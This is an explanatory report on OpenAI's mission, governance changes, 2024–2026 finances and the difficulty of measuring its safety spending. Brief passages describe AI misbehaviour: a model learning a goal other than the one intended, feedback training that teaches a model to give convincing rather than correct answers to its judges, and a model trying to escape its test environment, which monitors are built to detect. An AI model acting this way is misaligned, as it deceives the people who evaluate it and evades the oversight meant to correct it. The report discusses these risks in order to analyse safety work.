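# OpenAI's mission and its spending: products, safety work and the risk of catastrophe

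## What has OpenAI promised?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI is now a large business that sells AI models. Altman is its chief executive, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

OpenAI's stated mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its leaders have also warned that such AI could be catastrophic. The company spends most of its money on building, running and selling models. Whether that spending serves the mission depends a good deal on what the mission is, and OpenAI has worded it differently at different times.

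OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would act for long stretches without a person approving each step. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern model on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and it may learn a goal slightly different from the one they intended. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models, and it is usually a laboratory's largest cost.

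### Why a nonprofit

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as developing AI in whatever way would do the most good for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, reasoned roughly that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, though nobody could say when. It was hard to imagine how much good such AI could do, and just as hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly". When AI neared that level, the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. As a nonprofit, OpenAI would not answer to shareholders and would be free to publish its research and share its patents.

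Altman said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quoted that remark. In its early years, OpenAI also told the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

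The founders' argument has a gap. If human-level AI might do great damage, one could equally conclude that nobody should hurry to build it. The case for OpenAI also depends on such AI coming anyway, and on a well-meaning laboratory at the forefront making the result better. The founders assume both in their announcement without defending either.

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, has this wording, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same sentence. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible", without the word "safely", so it no longer limits the spread of AI to what safety allows.

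### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, and it is still the company's fullest statement of what it has promised. The Charter contains the mission sentence in its present form. OpenAI adds that it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Building AGI first is therefore a means to the mission, which OpenAI could in principle fulfil without ever building AGI.

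In the Charter's section on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the good of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty" (the duty to act in someone else's interest) is to humanity. It also warns that it will need substantial resources, so the need for money was in the Charter from the beginning.

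OpenAI makes two promises about long-term safety. The first is to do "the research required to make AGI safe" and to get other developers to adopt it. Read literally, this is very demanding, because making AGI safe might require a great deal of research.

The other is the best-known clause in the document. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is the only commitment in the Charter that could make OpenAI give up its business. Nearly everything in it depends on OpenAI's own judgement, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to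 AGI. It left the rest to case-by-case agreements.

In the Charter, OpenAI also added a premise that was missing in 2015. It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". People who accept this argument will see spending on more capable models as part of the safety plan, while those who reject it will think the spending intensifies the race that the Charter warns about.

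### Capped profit

Staying at the cutting edge was expensive. The founding donors had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that contributions totaled about $131 million from 2016 through 2019 and that expenses rose from $11 million in 2016 to $52 million in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for compute, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure suited it.

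OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. So one who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor signed a document accepting that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

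Most of the staff moved to the new company, and the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019. By 2024, the nonprofit that governed the company had one employee, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

In the same 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. This lasted about four months, until Microsoft became its preferred partner in July for commercializing technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that there was no contradiction. He said licensing existed "to fund our efforts to build AGI", and that OpenAI would not license anything if doing so ran against the mission.

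### Warnings

The 2019 announcement also listed OpenAI's fears: machines pursuing goals their operators had specified badly, malicious people subverting AI systems, and an economy that grows out of control without making lives better. Only the first is an alignment problem. In the same announcement, OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

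OpenAI's warnings became more specific in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made the company famous. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it called for independent audits before the release of new systems. It thought the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

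In May of that year Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the rival laboratories Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement did not commit anyone to act, but Altman can expect people to ask how much OpenAI spends on reducing a risk he ranks with nuclear war.

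### Foundation and corporation

The third structure dates from October 2025. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, recounts in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that investors had put in $6.6 billion a year earlier, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. In 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general later attached conditions to the deal.

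The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Both have the same mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at the closing of the deal:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
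| Microsoft | about 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Share sales since October 2025 may have changed the percentages.

The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the caps are gone and every shareholder now holds ordinary stock, which grows in value with the company. In 2019 OpenAI had expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, with the nonprofit owning the excess. If AGI proves that lucrative, the exchange was expensive for the nonprofit. If profits are more modest, the nonprofit probably does better than under the old rule, which might never have given it much.

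Ebrahim writes that the nonprofit board has in effect surrendered nearly three-quarters of its control. This confuses ownership with control. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, however much of the stock it owns. His stronger objections are that the two boards consist of almost the same people, who can hardly oversee themselves, and that the board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'.

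Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that both the business and the Foundation will advance the mission, and that the more the company earns, the more money the Foundation will have available to give away. The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

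### The word "safely"

American charities file a yearly return with the IRS that asks for their mission. The IRS can use the answer to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax years | Aim | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
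|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | As before, without a sentence on openly sharing plans | As before | Yes |
| 2020 | As before, without "as a whole" | As before | Yes |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
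| 2022–2023 | As before, but AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As before, plus "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

Altman signed the 2024 return in November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring. The word "safely" first appeared in the return for 2022, though Catherina Gioino (2026) wrongly reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, that it had been in every filing before the 2024 return. But every return until the last contained a promise of "safe" AI of some kind.

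Ebrahim, who was among the first to notice the deletion, takes it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also worries that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it rephrased the mission and that the words and approach "changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". A spokesperson had earlier told AP that the mission had stayed constant. This claim has some support. The short sentence had been in the Charter since 2018, so the change brought the tax form into line with wording that OpenAI already used elsewhere. Later in the same 2024 return, in the account of the year's activities, OpenAI still writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity".

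OpenAI's explanation is still incomplete. In it, OpenAI says it planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world", a phrase from the March 2019 announcement. That explains a rewording from those years, but not why OpenAI added "safely" to the form in 2022 and removed it two returns later, or why the new line omits "safe AGI".

The missing "safely" is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI changed their mind about safety. OpenAI also deleted its claim to be unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. That deletion is more significant because it matches an actual change, as OpenAI now has shareholders with no cap on what they can earn.

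### The principles of 2026

In April 2026 Altman published five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The first three are mostly about who gets to have AI. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will end up either with a handful of companies or with people at large. OpenAI's goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He writes that OpenAI must build products to empower people. OpenAI had no plans to make products in 2016 and treated them as a source of funds in 2019, but by 2026 they had become part of its purpose.

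Altman also ties the spending to this plan. He concedes that it can look odd to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", but says that this follows from a belief in universal prosperity. By his account, then, OpenAI is buying the compute mainly to spread benefits.

Altman discusses catastrophe mainly under the principle of resilience. His example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Society would then need defences that work against any pathogen, and he says OpenAI will draw significantly on the Foundation's resources for such work. He also says the company must make safe systems and keep doing "great work on technical alignment". He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The principles do not include the Charter's promise to stop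 competing with a rival and assist it, although OpenAI still publishes the Charter.

OpenAI now treats releasing models as a safety method. In 2019 it at first held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading to "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company now expects a series of ever more useful systems, each of which helps it learn about the next, rather than a single AGI moment to prepare for.

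The fifth principle, adaptability, lets OpenAI revise its principles. Altman promises to be open about when and why they change, and he can imagine periods in which OpenAI will "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

### Two readings of the mission

That last remark is an admission that the mission has two parts which can conflict. On one reading, the mission is to spread the benefits of AI by making it cheaply available to everyone and not letting a small group keep it for itself. Free access to ChatGPT and data centres that bring prices down then both serve the mission directly. As evidence of wide access, OpenAI (2026) reports in its public policy agenda that as many women as men use its tools and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than above.

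On the other reading, the mission is to avert catastrophe. AGI that kills people or takes away their control over the future benefits nobody, so a promise to "ensure" a benefit is first a promise to prevent that. Selling subscriptions then serves the mission only to the extent that it pays for safety work, helps the company learn how to make models safer or keeps it in a position to influence others.

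For much of OpenAI's work, it hardly matters whether the mission is to spread benefits or to avert catastrophe, since a model that does what its users want is both more useful and less dangerous. The difference matters when safety requires extra time or money. Suppose OpenAI could release a much better model this year, or spend another year checking that it is under control. Waiting would deprive hundreds of millions of people of something good, so only a sizeable risk would justify it if the mission is to spread benefits, but even a small risk may be enough if the mission is to avert catastrophe. The Charter lists both aims under separate headings without ranking them, although the 2015 sentence did rank them while it still ended in "safely".

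Altman joins the two by treating concentrated power as a catastrophe in its own right and wide access as the remedy. The argument is reasonable for that danger. But wide access does little about a misaligned system, because having more users doesn't make it better aligned. It may also increase the risk of misuse, since the danger in his own example of the pathogen grows as more people get hold of capable models.

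OpenAI has promised to share AGI's benefits and, in its Charter, to do the research that safety requires. Neither the mission sentence nor the Charter includes a budget for this, and the Charter sets no share of staff or compute for safety. Two later pledges did include figures: a fifth of OpenAI's compute for alignment, in July 2023, and $25 billion from the Foundation for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", in October 2025.

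## Where does OpenAI's money go, and how much of it is safety work?

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. The technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) published these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited accounts he had seen, and the Financial Times verified them independently. OpenAI is still a private company, so these leaked accounts are the best evidence of how it spends its money. They show fairly clearly what it spends on research, marketing and running its products, but they include no figure for safety. Any such figure has to be an estimate, which depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

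### The accounts for 2024 and 2025

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share of 2025 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn | 3.5× | |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.50bn | 2.8× | 22% |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn | 2.5× | 56% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn | 5.2× | 17% |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn | 1.7× | 5% |
| Total costs | $12.48bn | $34.0bn | 2.7× | 100% |
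| Operating loss | $8.78bn | $20.92bn | 2.4× | |

Cost of revenue is what a company pays to deliver its product. For OpenAI this is largely inference, which means running models it has already trained. Research and development covers training new models, the experiments behind them and the researchers' pay. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the Financial Times's rounded figures from the same accounts, about $19 billion for research and development and close to $6 billion for sales and marketing.

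Research made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, down from 63% the year before. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so the $19.18 billion it spent on research was also 147% of its revenue. A "research share" therefore means little without specifying whether it is a share of costs or revenue. Sales and marketing grew fastest, and its share of costs roughly doubled, from 9% to 17%.

OpenAI's accounts show that its products did not earn enough to pay for any of its research in 2024 or 2025, although Brockman said in 2019 that licensing existed to fund the work on AGI. In 2025, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after paying the cost of revenue, and it spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. The same subtraction for 2024 also gives a result just below zero. Investors therefore paid for the research in both years, including any safety work. But they invested partly because the products sell, and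 the marketing in 2025 should bring in revenue later.

About half of all the spending, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of this as research and development, which Zitron believes was most likely spent on training models, and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue.

### Why the net loss is so much larger

Depending on the report, OpenAI lost $8 billion, $21 billion or $39 billion in 2025. The $21 billion figure is the operating loss, which is costs minus revenue.

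To get from there to the net loss, OpenAI first added $41.55 billion for changes in the value of "convertible interests" and warrants, which are claims that investors can turn into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do these claims, and the increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Interest and other small items reduced the total slightly, to $60.35 billion. OpenAI then subtracted $17.87 billion and $3.95 billion as losses belonging to "noncontrolling" interests, a term that normally means outside part-owners, leaving a net loss of $38.53 billion.

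The operating loss is a better guide to OpenAI's priorities than the net loss, which includes changes in the value of investors' claims that aren't spending on chips or researchers. The operating loss grew 2.4 times. The nearly eightfold increase in Zitron's headline compares the two years' net losses ($5.09 billion and $38.53 billion), and most of that increase is due to accounting. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives the lowest figure, a loss closer to $8 billion without the one-time adjustment. This doesn't fit the accounts, because subtracting the $41.55 billion from the full $60.35 billion leaves nearly $19 billion.

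### The first nine months of 2026

OpenAI has grown quickly since then, and so have its losses. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports the results for the first two quarters. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter.

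Reporters have used two versions of OpenAI's losses. The "adjusted" operating loss leaves out the shares that OpenAI gives its employees as pay. Those shares cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Adding them to the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives $13.5 billion, the figure in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

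| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss including stock pay | Implied total costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7bn | – | $9.3bn | $15.0bn |
| Second quarter | $6.7bn | $10.1bn | $12.3bn | $19.0bn |
| Third quarter | $10.0bn | $10.9bn | $13.5bn | $23.5bn |

The last column, revenue plus the full operating loss, adds up to $57.5 billion in nine months, about 1.7 times what OpenAI spent in all of 2025. The adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. But Landymore reports that annualized revenue, a year's income projected from recent sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for.

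These reports do not break down the 2026 costs by purpose, so 2025 is the latest year with a figure for research. A safety budget that stayed the same in dollars while total costs grew this fast would have become a much smaller share of the total.

### Data-centre commitments

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had also signed contracts to buy $730.4 billion of computing power in future years, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026), a tally by a small website that tracks such contracts. The largest are about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data centre campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). By comparison, all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts.

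The $730 billion is a rough figure because it takes contracts at face value and includes maximum amounts that OpenAI may never reach. It is also higher than the roughly $600 billion of compute spending by 2030 that OpenAI told investors to expect in February 2026, according to Futurism, citing CNBC. OpenAI had previously talked about $1.4 trillion. The $730 billion may exceed the company's plans because the contracts run past 2030 or because OpenAI doesn't expect to use them in full.

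It is unclear how far these contracts commit OpenAI to spending the money. AIStockWire could not find cancellation terms for $688 billion of them, and OpenAI can partly cancel the remaining $42.4 billion. If OpenAI has to pay either way, slowing down for safety becomes more expensive, because it would owe the money without having the revenue from new models. However, OpenAI could move some of the contracted compute between uses, since the same chips can be used to train models, serve customers or run safety experiments.

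### What the compute is for

The most detailed outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, or 54% and 48% of the company's costs in those years.

Epoch AI has a fuller breakdown for 2024, based on documents OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research in 2024, and added this to the training costs because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. The totals are about $5 billion for research and development and about $2 billion for inference. Both are approximate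 because the documents included a projection for the last quarter and the two-year period is a guess.

Epoch then asked how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, meaning the runs that produced the models OpenAI released. For most models it estimated the number of calculations and converted that into a price. It worked out GPT-4.5, the most expensive, from the hardware:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 hours × price per chip-hour

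Epoch's ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low ends multiply to about $130 million and the high ends to about $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the released models together was about $500 million.

Only about a tenth of the research compute spending went into well-known models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they sold shares to the public. Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. Their share of the actual calculations is probably higher than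 their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute spending was split roughly evenly between research and inference, which would be about $8 billion each. An earlier Epoch AI article, using projections, put research at about $9 billion. The audited accounts suggest a higher figure, since they show $10.59 billion in research payments to Microsoft alone, nearly two-thirds of the reported $16.3 billion for all cloud compute. Some of those payments may have bought services other than compute, but if they did not, research took clearly more than half.

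Serving customers was still expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference and earned $6 billion in revenue from August to December 2025, the months after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, three times as much as the year before.

Experiments are the largest part of research compute in the 2024 estimate. They would include both alignment research and attempts to make models more capable, and outsiders can't distinguish the two from the spending figures.

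### Why no line says "safety"

OpenAI sorts its costs by function, as companies usually do, so spending on safety is spread across several categories. The salary of someone who studies whether models deceive their users is a research cost, as is the compute for that person's experiments. A system that checks customers' requests for signs of bomb-making probably falls under cost of revenue, and paying a lawyer to advise on AI regulation is a general and administrative cost.

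Outside analysts have not separated out safety spending either. When Epoch AI compares the spending of AI companies, it sorts costs into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Once OpenAI sells shares to the public, it will have to disclose more in its filings, and Denain and Wu hope that such filings will give better data on compute. But a filing could meet ordinary accounting standards without separating research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable. OpenAI would have to choose to separate the two and explain how it classified the research.

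### Three ways to count

There are at least three reasonable places to draw it.

| Definition | What counts | Where the cost probably appears |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Research on alignment and on catastrophic risks | Research and development |
| Middle | The above, plus testing models for dangerous abilities, security, and monitoring what models do | Mostly research and development and cost of revenue |
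| Broad | All of the above, plus everyday product safety and policy work | All four lines |

The narrow definition is closest to the Charter's promise to do "the research required to make AGI safe". It covers studies of how a model could learn to pursue the wrong goal, ways to detect this from the model's internal workings, and methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Hardly any customer pays for such work directly, so a company that cared only about next year's profits would do little of it. The amount a company does is therefore a good sign of how seriously it takes the danger. It doesn't reliably show how much the company has reduced that danger, because research helps only when someone applies it.

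The middle definition includes applying safety research. For example, a laboratory that discovers how to recognize a model trying to escape its test environment then has to run the detector on every test, which can cost far more than the discovery did. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Security is harder to classify. Keeping criminals and foreign governments from stealing a dangerous model lowers the risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI would guard the model anyway because it is the company's most valuable property.

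The broad definition also includes work against spam, fraud and harmful content, protections for children, and the staff who deal with governments. Much of this is valuable, and some of it helps with larger dangers, since a team that finds fraudsters can also learn to find people asking about pathogens. But almost any large internet company has teams like these, whether or not it worries about catastrophe. Policy work is especially doubtful as safety spending, because the same lobbyist may argue for one safety law and against another. A subsidy for cyberdefence could also count as either safety work or a way to win customers.

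The middle definition is probably the most useful for judging whether OpenAI spends in proportion to its warnings. The narrow one leaves out safeguards that may matter most when something goes wrong. Under the broad one, OpenAI could raise its safety spending by hiring more content moderators, without doing anything about the dangers that Altman compared to nuclear war.

Each definition can also cover either the whole cost of an activity or only the part that safety adds. If OpenAI tests a model for two months and would have spent one of those months looking for ordinary faults anyway, safety added one month. The added cost is a better measure of priorities, but it is much harder to find out because it requires knowing what the company would have done otherwise.

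### Training from human feedback

Some work cannot be classified as safety or product work by looking at what people do, because it improves both safety and sales. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers from a model and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

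Alignment researchers developed the method because it is much easier to ask people to choose between options than to write down what they want. It also became commercially important. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, an early language model that often rambled or ignored the question. Testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The new models also made up facts less often and, when told to be respectful, produced less abusive text. The feedback training for the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained with much the same method.

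It is unclear whether the cost of such training counts as safety spending. The training was alignment research in the plain sense that it made a model do what its users intended. It also helped turn an awkward research model into a product with hundreds of millions of users, and so probably intensified the race that the Charter warns about. The method has a weakness that matters more as models improve, because people reward answers that look right to them. A model may therefore learn to give convincing answers when it can't give correct ones, or when its judges can't tell the difference.

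An accountant would call training from feedback a joint cost, like the cost of raising a sheep for both wool and meat. An analyst can count all, some or none of it as safety spending, and no fact about the training makes one choice correct. That choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI spent $0.95 billion on undisputed safety research in 2025 and another $1 billion on training from feedback, safety would make up 2.8% of all costs without the feedback training and 5.7% with it.

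### Safetywashing

Research on "safetywashing" offers a way to test such claims with data. The word, modelled on "greenwashing", means passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether researchers' safety tests measure anything other than general ability.

The researchers gave dozens of language models standard tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to best account for the differences among models. Then they checked how closely the scores on each safety test followed the capability score. If the two rise together, a developer can do better on the safety test by building a larger model, without doing any safety work.

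Scores on many of the safety tests closely tracked capability, including scores on a well-known test of truthfulness and one of moral knowledge. Scores on other tests did not, such as those of whether a model resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues proposed that AI safety research should mean work on goals that are measurably separate from general gains in capability.

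If applied to a budget, this rule would exclude much of what a company might like to count as safety spending. Money that makes models more truthful only by making them more knowledgeable would count as capability research, while money spent on resistance to misuse would count as safety. One advantage of the rule is that it depends on results rather than on what a team calls itself.

This rule shouldn't be the only one used to decide what counts as safety work. Capability and truthfulness have tended to rise together across models, but that doesn't mean they always will, or that truthfulness doesn't matter. A method that made a powerful system reliably follow its users' intentions would be a major success for alignment research. It would almost certainly make the system more useful too, so a strict reading of the rule might exclude it. Such work does need less protection in a budget, because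 OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to fund safety work that also helps sell its products. Underspending is most likely on safety work that brings in no revenue or reduces it.

### Money, compute or people

Even with an agreed definition of safety work, one still has to choose how to measure it. Dollars combine salaries, chips and other costs in one unit and allow comparison with marketing or total costs, but they don't show how much work was done. Safety spending can double because researchers' pay has doubled, or fall while the work grows because compute has become cheaper. Spending records also leave out the revenue a company gives up when it postpones a launch, which may be its most expensive safety measure.

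Compute is often the scarcest resource in an AI lab, so how managers allocate it is a good guide to their priorities. A team with plenty of money for salaries can still wait weeks for chips. That is presumably why OpenAI's best-known safety pledge was about compute, though the Superalignment team reportedly received far less than the fifth it was promised. However, measuring safety work by compute gives more weight to work that needs many chips. Running a monitor over millions of conversations uses an enormous amount of compute, while developing a theory of why a model might deceive its trainers, or writing the rules for when to stop a training run, may use almost none.

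The amount of compute promised also depends on what the percentage is measured against. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, 20% of research compute is 10% of all compute. A company could also keep a promise about the compute it has now while using most of its new compute for other work. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025. A safety team that had a fifth of that computing power at the start of the year and gained none would have had less than a twentieth by the end.

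Headcount is easier for outsiders to follow, because people list their jobs publicly and companies advertise vacancies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of OpenAI's job postings, which could be used to estimate how many are for safety roles. But vacancies are an imperfect guide to the number of staff, since a team that keeps losing people will advertise more of them. Job titles vary too, so an engineer who spends half the week on a monitoring system may or may not have "safety" in the title. A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as the one person who can block a release.

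Headcount is also becoming less informative because researchers are making more use of AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own), valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. If AI does a growing part of the research, ten people with a large compute allowance may achieve more than fifty without one. This also makes the compute figures harder to interpret, because running a model to help with OpenAI's own research is both inference and research.

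Anyone checking a claim about safety spending would do best to ask for all three measures. A team with many people but little compute probably can't test its ideas on the largest models, while one with a lot of compute but few people may mostly be running monitors. Even a team that does well on all three may lack authority, and a small group that can stop a launch may do more for safety than a large one that can only publish papers.

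### A worked example

The table below shows how large the sums would be under different assumptions. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the accounts. The percentages in the first column were chosen to cover a wide range and are not estimates of what OpenAI spends.

| Assumed safety share of research and development | Amount | Share of all 2025 costs | Compared with sales and marketing |
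|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.19bn | 0.6% | 3% |
| 5% | $0.95bn | 2.8% | 17% |
| 20% | $3.8bn | 11% | 66% |

OpenAI spent about $93 million a day in 2025. A 1% safety share would equal two days of that spending, a 5% share about ten days, and a 20% share about six weeks.

Even the lower amounts are large by most standards, though small for a company of OpenAI's size. In the 5% case, OpenAI would have spent nearly twice as much on safety in 2025 as Epoch estimates it spent on the final training runs of all the models it released from spring 2024 to spring 2025. That would fund a great deal of alignment research. It might satisfy someone who thinks the problem needs a few hundred good researchers and enough chips, but someone who thinks safety should keep pace with capability would compare it with the other 95%.

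The example fits the narrow definition best, because nearly all of that work falls under research and development. Under the middle or broad definition, some of the spending falls under other expenses, so the total could be higher. If monitoring customers' conversations made up 2% of the cost of revenue, it would add $0.15 billion, which would almost double the lowest case but hardly change the highest.

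Growth in spending matters as much as the starting share. Suppose OpenAI spent 5% of its research budget on safety in 2024, or $0.39 billion, and the same amount in 2025. Safety spending would not have been cut, but its share would have fallen to 2% because the research budget grew. To stay at 5%, OpenAI would have had to add more than half a billion dollars in a year and find useful ways to spend it. That is hard in a field with few experienced researchers, although compute is easier to add than people.

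Even if OpenAI had spent 20% of its research budget on safety, that would have been well below the $5.73 billion it spent on sales and marketing. Matching that figure would have taken 30% of the research budget. Under the proposal that AI developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, OpenAI would have had to spend about $6.3 billion.

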